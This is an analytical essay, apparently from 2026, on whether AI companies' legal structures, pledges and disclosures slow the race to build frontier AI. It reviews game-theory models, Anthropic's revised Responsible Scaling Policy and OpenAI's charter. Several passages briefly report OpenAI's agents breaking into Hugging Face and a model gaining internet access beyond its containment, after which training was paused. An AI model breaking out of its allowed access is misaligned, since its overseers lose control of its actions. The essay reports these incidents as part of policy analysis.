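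The Index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, which xAI did not do, and for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Much of the scoring depends on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. The experts finished scoring before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

Legal requirements may explain some of the improvement that the Index records. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. These requirements applied to the companies whatever their legal form.

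### Decisions that cost money or time

Decisions to forgo an advantage are better evidence than grades of what a developer will give up. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Google and Anthropic both had chatbots that they had not released to the public. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by that summer and held it back, partly for fear of speeding up the race. Google was holding back LaMDA to protect its reputation. CNBC reported that December that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Google, which had no public mission, and Anthropic, which was founded for safety, therefore made the same choice, and both released chatbots within months of ChatGPT's success.

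Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. By then the government was also deciding when models came out, so later delays are harder to attribute to the companies' own restraint.

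OpenAI has provided the clearest recent examples of a developer pausing work. On 18 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this second pause and the tighter controls that followed.

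Eleven days without training is expensive for a frontier developer, and OpenAI stopped without waiting for rivals to do the same. But it was responding to failures in its own containment, and an ordinary company might also pause for that reason, as a carmaker stops a production line to fix a fault. OpenAI's foundation may have made the decision easier, but there is no public evidence that the foundation ordered either pause.

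OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public. In June, Axios expected its filing to be public by the time Anthropic set a price, but by November a listing looked unlikely before 2027. The delay spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price for a while, but it isn't evidence of caution, since OpenAI is raising money privately at a proposed valuation of $1.25 trillion. An expert interviewed by Fortune worried that if the foundation's control made a listing difficult, OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to relax their 2025 agreement.

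The companies' positions on safety laws do not follow legal form neatly either. In August 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Google and Meta opposed it, as did OpenAI, which was still under full non-profit control. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, three months after xAI stopped being a PBC. Anthropic later backed SB 53, a milder California law on transparency. But in 2026 it also circulated a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, as Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

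Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but by 2026 all four were seeking defence partnerships. All four have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did give up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Even so, when journalists asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the model.

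### Has Anthropic given up revenue for its mission?

Amodei has written that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was a substantial sacrifice for a company whose 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, though it would be only about 1% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026.

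In an exchange with Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, Amodei offered more examples, including the delay to Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, and strict filters on questions about biology, which sometimes block legitimate users. He also listed Anthropic's support for limits on exporting advanced chips to China and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin had listed counterexamples, including about $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

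Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks outside circumstances forced some of them. Anthropic's support for chip controls is also weaker evidence than its biology filters or its dispute with the Pentagon. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so a purely commercial company might support them, whereas rivals could pick up the customers Anthropic lost through the filters and the dispute.

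Still, Amodei's list contains no decision to build the next model more slowly. It consists of limits on who may use Anthropic's models, support for new laws, published reports and the gift of stock. Much of Calvin's list is about building faster. A developer can give up substantial revenue by turning away customers and still race, and Anthropic appears to do both.

### Pressure from people who cannot vote

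In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, summarises their theory and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The theory assumes that shareholders have consciences but feel responsible only for outcomes they can affect. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and plans to raise profits by polluting. One shareholder would make $1,000 by selling, but would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were theirs alone. If their shares have only a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth just 50 cents to them, so they sell. The other shareholders do the same, even if all of them would have voted to keep the company clean. Directors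 who want to keep their jobs therefore pollute before a bidder arrives. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise profit.

Hart and Zingales suggest protecting a company by writing its purpose into its charter, giving some shares extra votes, or creating a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic now has a version of each. No bidder can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market while the founders hold their majority.

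The Harvard chapter argues that these defences leave out "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers on whom AI companies depend most and who also have a large stake in the companies' future profits. They do not need votes to influence a company, because they can leave or withhold what it needs. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft used this leverage to bring Altman back in 2023.

Anthropic has superstakeholders too. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, although their shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic has also promised them $110 billion and $114.5 billion respectively for computing. Anthropic's employees own a great deal of stock, and the listing will make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. But Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did in 2023, since it also buys computing from Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

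The computing contracts may create more pressure than any supplier could. By November Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company must pay for much of this whether or not it uses the computers, so slowing down would save it little money. OpenAI is in a similar position. In November 2025 it put its own commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

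Anthropic could still afford to pause in the near term, because it could make the next year's payments without selling anything. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale and a related private placement raised another $107 billion. But it can pay the full $895 billion only if it keeps growing for years, and its leaders have to decide now how fast to build the models that are supposed to produce that growth.

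### Do all legal forms follow the market?

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, it reaches the broadest conclusion about legal form, that all three companies "move to the beat of the market". In *Coming Soon* (2026), the study's announcement, Lévesque adds that share listings will weaken the incentive to put mission first, but will also bring stricter disclosure rules and new opportunities for activist shareholders. At Anthropic, the founders could still outvote activist shareholders who asked awkward questions.

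The comparison is good evidence against the claim that a special legal form is enough to keep a company to its mission. One clear failure would refute that claim, and OpenAI's removal of its profit caps probably qualifies. The comparison is much weaker evidence that legal form makes no difference. Non-profit hospitals moved into home health care when for-profit hospitals did, but to a much smaller extent, and a study that recorded only the direction of change would have missed this. To detect a similar difference among AI developers, Lévesque would need many decisions in which mission and profit clearly conflicted, and some measure of what each company gave up.

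Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal form from the effects of founders' beliefs and staff. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and later chose an unusual structure because they were already worried about safety. Those worries would probably have influenced their decisions in an ordinary company too, and they also attracted employees who shared them. If Anthropic is more careful than Meta, the reason might be its founders' beliefs or its staff, and its legal form might be just another result of those beliefs.

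Funding could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise large sums from investors. If a special legal form makes a company more cautious but dependence on investors makes it less so, the two effects could cancel out, and the companies would look alike even though form mattered. Market position matters too, because a company with an established business has more to lose from a scandal, as Google's caution over LaMDA suggests.

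DeepMind is the closest case we have for separating the effect of a developer's founders from that of its legal form. Its leaders wanted independence from Google, but Google refused, and the laboratory still received nearly the same overall grade as OpenAI. This suggests that the people and the parent company's resources may matter more than the legal structure. But we can't know how an independent DeepMind would have behaved. It might have been even more cautious, or it might have run out of money.

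Tracking OpenAI through its restructuring is not a much better way to isolate the effect of legal form. After the caps on investors' profits ended, its grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Index. Over the same period, its models became far more capable and its competition with Anthropic intensified, and either change could explain such a small drop.

### Did safety-minded founders add competitors?

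Some of the companies may have made the race worse merely by entering it, which a comparison of their conduct would not show. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded by people who feared that someone else would win. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google to control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and Musk then started xAI partly as an answer to OpenAI.

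The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumes that firms split a fixed pool of resources, and it predicts more haste when there are more firms. In practice the pool was not fixed, because some of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026 might never have gone into AI otherwise, though some might have gone to OpenAI. Either way, Anthropic's success gave its rivals a reason to hurry.

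The defence is that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that it is better to have a careful company at the front, where it can spread good practices and influence the law. Safety frameworks offer some support for this, since Anthropic published an early one and its rivals followed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that Anthropic is so different and argues that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

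Anthropic might once have been the kind of public-spirited follower whose presence lets the leader take more care, but it is now one of the leaders and intends to remain one. It has the highest grade in the Index, but it is also helping to finance a competitor with one of the lowest grades, having agreed to pay SpaceXAI $120.5 billion for computing.

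## When does a promise, or openness, slow a rival?

No legal form has clearly made one AI developer slower than another. A developer's promise could still slow the race if it changed what rivals did, which depends largely on what would happen if one of them cheated.

If a developer unilaterally promises to take full precautions whatever happens, and everyone believes it, a rival can race ahead knowing the developer will never retaliate. The promise may slow a rival that was racing mainly out of fear, since in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues a convincing commitment to go slower makes winning less urgent for everyone else. But a rival that wants the prize will take the lead, and the careful developer will lose customers, investors and influence.

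A developer that makes a conditional commitment will race if its rivals do, so it keeps the threat of retaliation. Whether that threat deters a rival depends on how soon the developer would notice the rival racing and how much the rival cares about what happens afterwards.

### How quickly a breach has to come to light

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each earn 3 a month while both are careful. If one secretly races, it earns 5 a month until the other finds out, after which both race and each earn 1 a month. Let *k* be the number of months detection takes, and let *δ* be how much next month counts compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next month is worth 0.9 today.

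A developer that stays careful earns 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A developer that cheats earns 5 for *k* months and 1 afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4*δ*<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *δ*). Staying careful is at least as good when

*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.5

If *δ* is 0.9, a developer must detect a breach within six months to deter cheating, because 0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53 and 0.9<sup>7</sup> is 0.48. If *δ* is 0.8, it must do so within three. A developer that has promised to be careful whatever its rival does never retaliates, which has the same effect as never detecting the breach, so the rival always gains by cheating.

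*δ* may be low because developers are impatient, but also because the race may end suddenly. For instance, one developer may build a system so capable that nobody can catch up, which leaves no later months in which to retaliate. If *δ* would otherwise be 0.9, an 11% chance each month that the race ends lowers it to about 0.8 and halves the time available for detection. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that very fast progress would make AI development more like a game that the companies play only once. Conditional commitments are therefore most fragile when developers think very powerful AI is close.

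The example also assumes that a cheat loses its whole advantage once its rival responds. If its head start instead lets it keep earning 2 a month, and *δ* is 0.9, cheating must be detected within three months to be deterred. If the head start is worth 3 a month, the cheat ends up no worse off than if it had stayed careful, so even a one-month delay is too long.

Retaliating for ever is a harsh response to what might be a misunderstanding. Askell and colleagues point out that developers may not agree on what counts as a breach, and that a little forgiveness can stop one mistake from destroying trust. In this example, forgiveness weakens the deterrent only slightly. When *δ* is 0.9, the threat of racing for a year before returning to caution still deters a breach if it would be detected within five months. If the developers would race for only six months, detection must come within three.

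### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues use a small model with five quantities, each corresponding to a way of making cooperation more likely. A developer has more reason to be careful if it is more confident that its rival will be careful (*p*), gains more when both are careful (*a*), loses less when only its rival cuts corners (*b*), gains less when it alone cuts corners (*c*), or suffers more when both do (*d*).

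Customers who pay extra for safe products raise *a* and *b*. Fines and liability lower *c* and *d*. A conditional promise mainly raises *b*, because a developer can stop being cautious if its rival cheats. Information about a rival's conduct raises *p* if the rival is behaving well. Trust can also build or unravel on its own, since a developer that visibly trusts its rival more or less gives the rival a reason to do the same.

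A close race makes cooperation harder, because cheating is more likely to change who wins and each side knows the other is tempted. Disagreement about the danger also makes cooperation harder. A company that thinks the risks are small sees little harm in cutting corners, and its more worried competitors know this, so they have less reason to expect it to keep a promise.

Experience in other industries suggests that promises between competitors work better when an outsider can punish a breach. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which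 can monitor it and impose real penalties.

### Pledges, cheats and honest risk-takers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers decide at every step whether to follow safety precautions. A developer that ignores them saves money and moves *s* times as fast, but runs a risk *r* of a setback that wipes out all its gains. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they tie. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning most.

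In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Two careless developers share it *s* times sooner than two careful ones would, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Both would therefore do better by being careful when

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a careful developer that meets a careless one wins nothing, while the careless one stands to take the whole prize. Against an equal mix of careful and careless rivals, being careful pays better only when

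*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.

Copying a rival's last move does not solve this problem in a short race. A developer that starts careful and then matches its rival has already fallen one step behind, which is enough to lose the prize. In a long race, where the income from each step matters more than the final prize, careful developers and those that match their rivals both do well. As in the example with *δ*, retaliation deters cheating only if enough of the race remains.

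*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the short race. Before the race starts, each developer may pledge to be careful, and the pledges take effect only if both developers make them. If a developer then breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to pledge may take risks without penalty.

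Pledges work mainly because some developers keep their word with other pledgers, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refuses to pledge. A refuser gains no head start over these developers, because they race too. Two pledgers also do better than two refusers whenever *r* is above 33%. Careful behaviour can therefore spread in much of the range where it would otherwise die out.

The table compares pledges with a blanket rule that punishes all careless development. The risk levels again assume that carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

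| Risk of a setback | What is best for the developers | If all carelessness is punishable | If only broken pledges are punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking risks | Cheap, strong punishment suppresses risk-taking | Most refuse to pledge and take risks openly |
| 33% to 78% | Being careful | Carelessness remains common if punishing is expensive | Carelessness is less common, though some cheats survive if punishing is expensive |
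| Above 78% | Being careful | Most are careful | Most are careful |

Pledges work better than a blanket rule when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. A regulator does not have to estimate the risk, because developers sort themselves into those that pledge and those that do not. The results are similar whether a rival or an institution punishes.

The scheme fails if punishment is weak or slows the punisher too much. Cheats survive when punishment slows them and the punisher equally, and developers take less care in the middle range when an institution imposes a smaller penalty. Han and colleagues' model also lets developers see and punish a breach by the next step, so it leaves out the long delays that undermine a promise in the first example.

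A more serious problem is that the model includes only what happens to the developers. Their 2019 paper finds that sharing the harm among the competitors makes little difference, but it also leaves out losses to people outside the race. In the example above, taking risks is "best" even when each developer has a 30% chance of losing everything. That might be acceptable if the danger is a failed product, but hardly if it is an accident that kills members of the public. A scheme that lets the boldest developer opt out is not enough when a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders.

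It may help to win over the companies with the most competitors first. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model a similar race on a network in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. Carelessness is much less common when a few developers have many more competitors than the rest, and influencing those few can change how everyone behaves. Carelessness falls very little when all developers have the same number of competitors. Frontier developers mostly compete with one another, so their race looks more like this second case.

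### Why knowing a rival's position can be dangerous

A conditional commitment requires a developer to be open about its conduct, meaning what precautions it takes and whether it follows its own rules. Openness about capability instead lets rivals see how good a developer's models are and how quickly they are improving. A developer can also release the technology itself by publishing its code or its model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

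Armstrong and colleagues found that openness about capability can increase danger. In their model, a leader that knows it is ahead by Δ can set its safety level at Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, has to guess how far ahead or behind it is. If there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between zero and some maximum, such a team chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*).

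Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2, enmity is 0.8, and a team with a capability of 1.5 knows nothing about its rival. It chooses a safety level of 0.83. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.5, it raises its safety level by 0.17 to 1, which is complete safety. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.4, it lowers its safety level by 0.7 to about 0.13. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 27% when each team knows only its own capability and 35% when both capabilities are public.

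Even in this model, openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 81% when they are private and 79% when they are public. Complete safety would need a lead of 0.8, which is impossible in this range, so the leader becomes more careful with any extra lead it learns about. With the wider range, much of the lead adds no safety because the leader is already completely safe.

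The fastest team always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. They let *m* stand for how decisive the race is, and a team's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e<sup>−*m* × *g*</sup>)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *g* is the team's lead in speed. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 77% chance if *m* is 6, and near certainty if *m* is very large.

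Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes the safer option once decisiveness (*m*) falls below about 6. Two teams that know they are almost level cut their precautions the most in a highly decisive race, but they also have the most to gain by restoring them once speed matters less. Teams that do not know their rival's position adjust more slowly.

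Their historical examples illustrate how information can either prevent a race or start one. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. But the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 started a race by showing the United States that it was behind. The United States was close enough to launch its own satellite four months later. These examples do not test the theory, since many other things were happening in the Cold War.

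Nobody has measured how much a lead in the AI race affects who wins. Developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. If AI starts to speed up its own development substantially, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and publishing detailed capability comparisons would become riskier.

### How people behaved when they could see everything

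*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment on how people respond to a rival's conduct and position. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player ran one of two companies in a race. In every round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

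Unsafe development also paid more in each round, but a winner who had used it could lose everything. For a player who was always unsafe, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both were always safe. Players in that group still chose the unsafe option 56% of the time after the first round, as did players in the 60% group. The figure was 64% in the 10% group.

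The experimenters had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The results about rivals come from analyses the experimenters had not planned, so those results are better treated as ideas to test in another experiment.

Players tended to copy their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round. For players who had just been safe, the figure was about 1.9 in a more detailed analysis. It fell to 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players being paired by chance.

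The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, the players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to make unsafe choices.

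The experiment also differs from the AI race because an unsafe player endangered only their own winnings. Players could always see their opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding any of this would have made them play more safely. If players really were copying each other, openness about conduct can spread unsafe play as well as safe play, at least among players who have made no promises to each other.

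### When developers give the technology away

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that publishing code and research would make the final stage of a race closer, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. Suppose it takes six months to make a finished system safe. A developer that is a year ahead can spend those months and still win, but in a close race it would lose its lead to a less careful rival. The same applies to a precaution that makes an AI run much more slowly. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

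Releasing the technology also makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI, which is the main argument for it. Some people hope that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, but Bostrom doubts this, partly because systems that share code may share a flaw. He is much more favourable to openness about safety techniques and about an organisation's goals, which lets outsiders help with safety work and judge what the organisation is trying to do.

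Free models can also weaken the commercial reason to race. Suppose customers value a company's current model at 100 and a free one at 70, so the company can charge up to 30. If its next model would be worth 130, it could charge 60 for that, a gain of 30. But if the free model improves to 110, the company can charge nothing for its current model and only 20 for the next one. The gain from upgrading falls to 20, and the company may decide the next model is not worth its cost. This argument applies to a company that wants revenue. A government that wants military superiority, or a developer that expects the first very powerful AI to decide the outcome of the race, will care more about how much a free model helps it catch up.

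Developers are most likely to release their models openly when they are behind. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival, or as little behind it, as possible. Releasing a model brings improvements from outside contributors but also helps competitors. The developer benefits when the release improves its own position more than its best rival's.

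Suppose the leader's progress stands at 100, the second developer's at 95 and the third's at 80. If the third releases its model, it might gain 4 from outside contributors while the leader gains only 1 by learning from the release, narrowing the gap between them from 20 to 17. If the leader releases its model, it might also gain 4, but the second developer could gain 7, cutting the lead from 5 to 2. The third developer therefore has a reason to release its model that the leader lacks, and open release can be a way of racing even if the developer describes it as a gift to the public.

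Mladenovic and colleagues also ask when releasing a model is good for society, but they measure this by total scientific progress, so their answer does not count any harm from developers abandoning precautions.

Open release is hard to include in a conditional commitment because a developer can stop publishing new models if its rivals cheat, but it can't take back weights that others have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, so a company can't easily predict what its competitors will publish. The paper recommends linking the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, which would at least give developers a rule to hold one another to.

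Sharing discoveries with one rival on agreed terms could slow a race, whereas sharing them with everyone might speed it up. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a leading state shares some discoveries and a trailing state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Similarly, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Sharing can succeed where cash would fail because it lets the trailing state keep up well enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. If the trailing state dropped out in return for regular payments instead, it might fall so far behind that the leader no longer needed to pay it.

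When the prize for coming first is large, this bargain works only if the gap is moderate. A state that is almost level with the leader would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share anything.

### What developers should reveal

Developers that have made a conditional commitment should reveal as much as they can about their conduct, and quickly. In the first example, when *δ* is 0.9, the promise holds if detection takes six months but not if it takes seven. Without a commitment, the same information could do harm, because a developer that sees its rival skipping tests may skip them too. Publishing safety techniques is useful with or without a commitment, since it makes it easier for every developer to be careful.

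The case for revealing capability is much weaker. Revealing a developer's position calms the race when the developer is far ahead, but if it disclosed only then, rivals would soon learn to treat silence as a sign that the race was close. A consistent rule about what to publish, and when, would avoid this problem, although it would sometimes reveal a narrow gap.

A developer also can't easily be open about its conduct without revealing its capabilities. If it reports that its new model passed a test for dangerous hacking skills, competitors learn something about both its precautions and its progress. An outside evaluator could see the details and tell rivals only whether the developer had kept its promise, but even that would not always conceal its progress. If a developer has promised to pause once its models reach a certain level of capability, rivals can infer from the pause that its models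 have reached that level.

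## What have developers promised about competing, and have they kept it?

A rival can rely on a conditional commitment only if it knows what triggers the commitment and trusts whoever decides that the trigger has occurred. For most of the promises AI developers have made about competing, the company that made the promise also decides whether the trigger has occurred.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

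The boldest promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a like-minded, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to later agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise binds only OpenAI, and OpenAI decides when it applies. To decide, it would have to estimate a competitor's chance of success without seeing the competitor's unreleased models. It would also have to judge the competitor's values, and the leaders of these companies rarely think well of each other's values. The charter includes no way for employees, regulators or the competitor to argue that the promise applies.

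The promise also applies only if a careful rival gets close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI and the rival were about equally close, OpenAI could keep competing without breaking its word, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Nobody can show that it should have, since that would mean proving what OpenAI believed about a rival's prospects and values. The clause therefore gives rivals little reason to slow down.

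### Clauses that let safeguards slip when rivals' do

OpenAI and Google have also included clauses about competitors in their safety frameworks, which describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will apply. These clauses have the opposite effect from the charter, because a rival's conduct can release the company from a duty.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let itself relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised two months earlier, is looser and sets no such conditions.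 Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

There is a reasonable argument behind both clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds less danger than the first. But the same argument makes safeguards easier to drop than to restore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack and each further one adds 1 point, because an attacker needs only one model. With five unguarded models, the chance is 14%, and each of the last four developers could truthfully have said it added little. If the first developer then restores its safeguards, the chance falls only to 13%.

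The clauses might deter a rival from dropping its safeguards, since others could then drop theirs and remove its advantage. But if the threat fails and they do so, the public bears much of the harm. OpenAI's duty to announce any change at least lets other companies and regulators respond. Google's wording would let safeguards weaken gradually without anyone having to explain why.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

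Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter controls on security and release than the last. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without the controls for its level, and to pause training if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but Anthropic would still consult governments.

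Anthropic weakened this pledge well before dropping it. In October 2024 it added a footnote under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added its own competitor clause six months later.

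Two changes in 2025 made Anthropic's policy easier to satisfy. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in March the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand. That change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, a danger that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect.

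Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in a complete rewrite of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

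Some race models support Anthropic's argument. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone, so one company's extra care achieves nothing. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a convincing commitment to go slower makes rivals less desperate to win. If rivals believed Anthropic's pledge to pause, removing it gave them a reason to hurry. Anthropic's argument addresses how a pause would affect the company, but not how promising one might affect its rivals.

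Critics can also reply that none of this was new. Anthropic had well-funded competitors in 2023, and a promise to be careful whatever rivals do is only worth making because rivals might not be careful. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of a situation it feared, which it conceded in the new policy "has not yet arisen".

The timing adds to the suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Anthropic replaced the old policy when it was about to face stricter requirements under it. That doesn't prove the motive, since a policy's flaws also become clearer as a developer nears its thresholds.

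Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised the separate worry in *TIME* that, without fixed thresholds to force a decision, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic answers that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid, and that a developer should instead have to argue convincingly that its systems are safe. That may well be the better standard, but rivals will find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic has met it.

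Anthropic did take on some new duties in the rewrite. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the power to approve the outside experts who review these reports. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than hard commitments.

### What Anthropic still promises if rivals are careful

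An appendix to the policy, headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", replaced the pledge to pause with three narrower promises. The table gives them as they stand in version 3.4.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
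| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of the same kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

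Anthropic's promise for when it is clearly ahead applies when taking precautions would set it back least. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a large enough lead takes full precautions even without a promise. The promise could still restrain a leader that wanted to extend its lead or that underestimated the danger.

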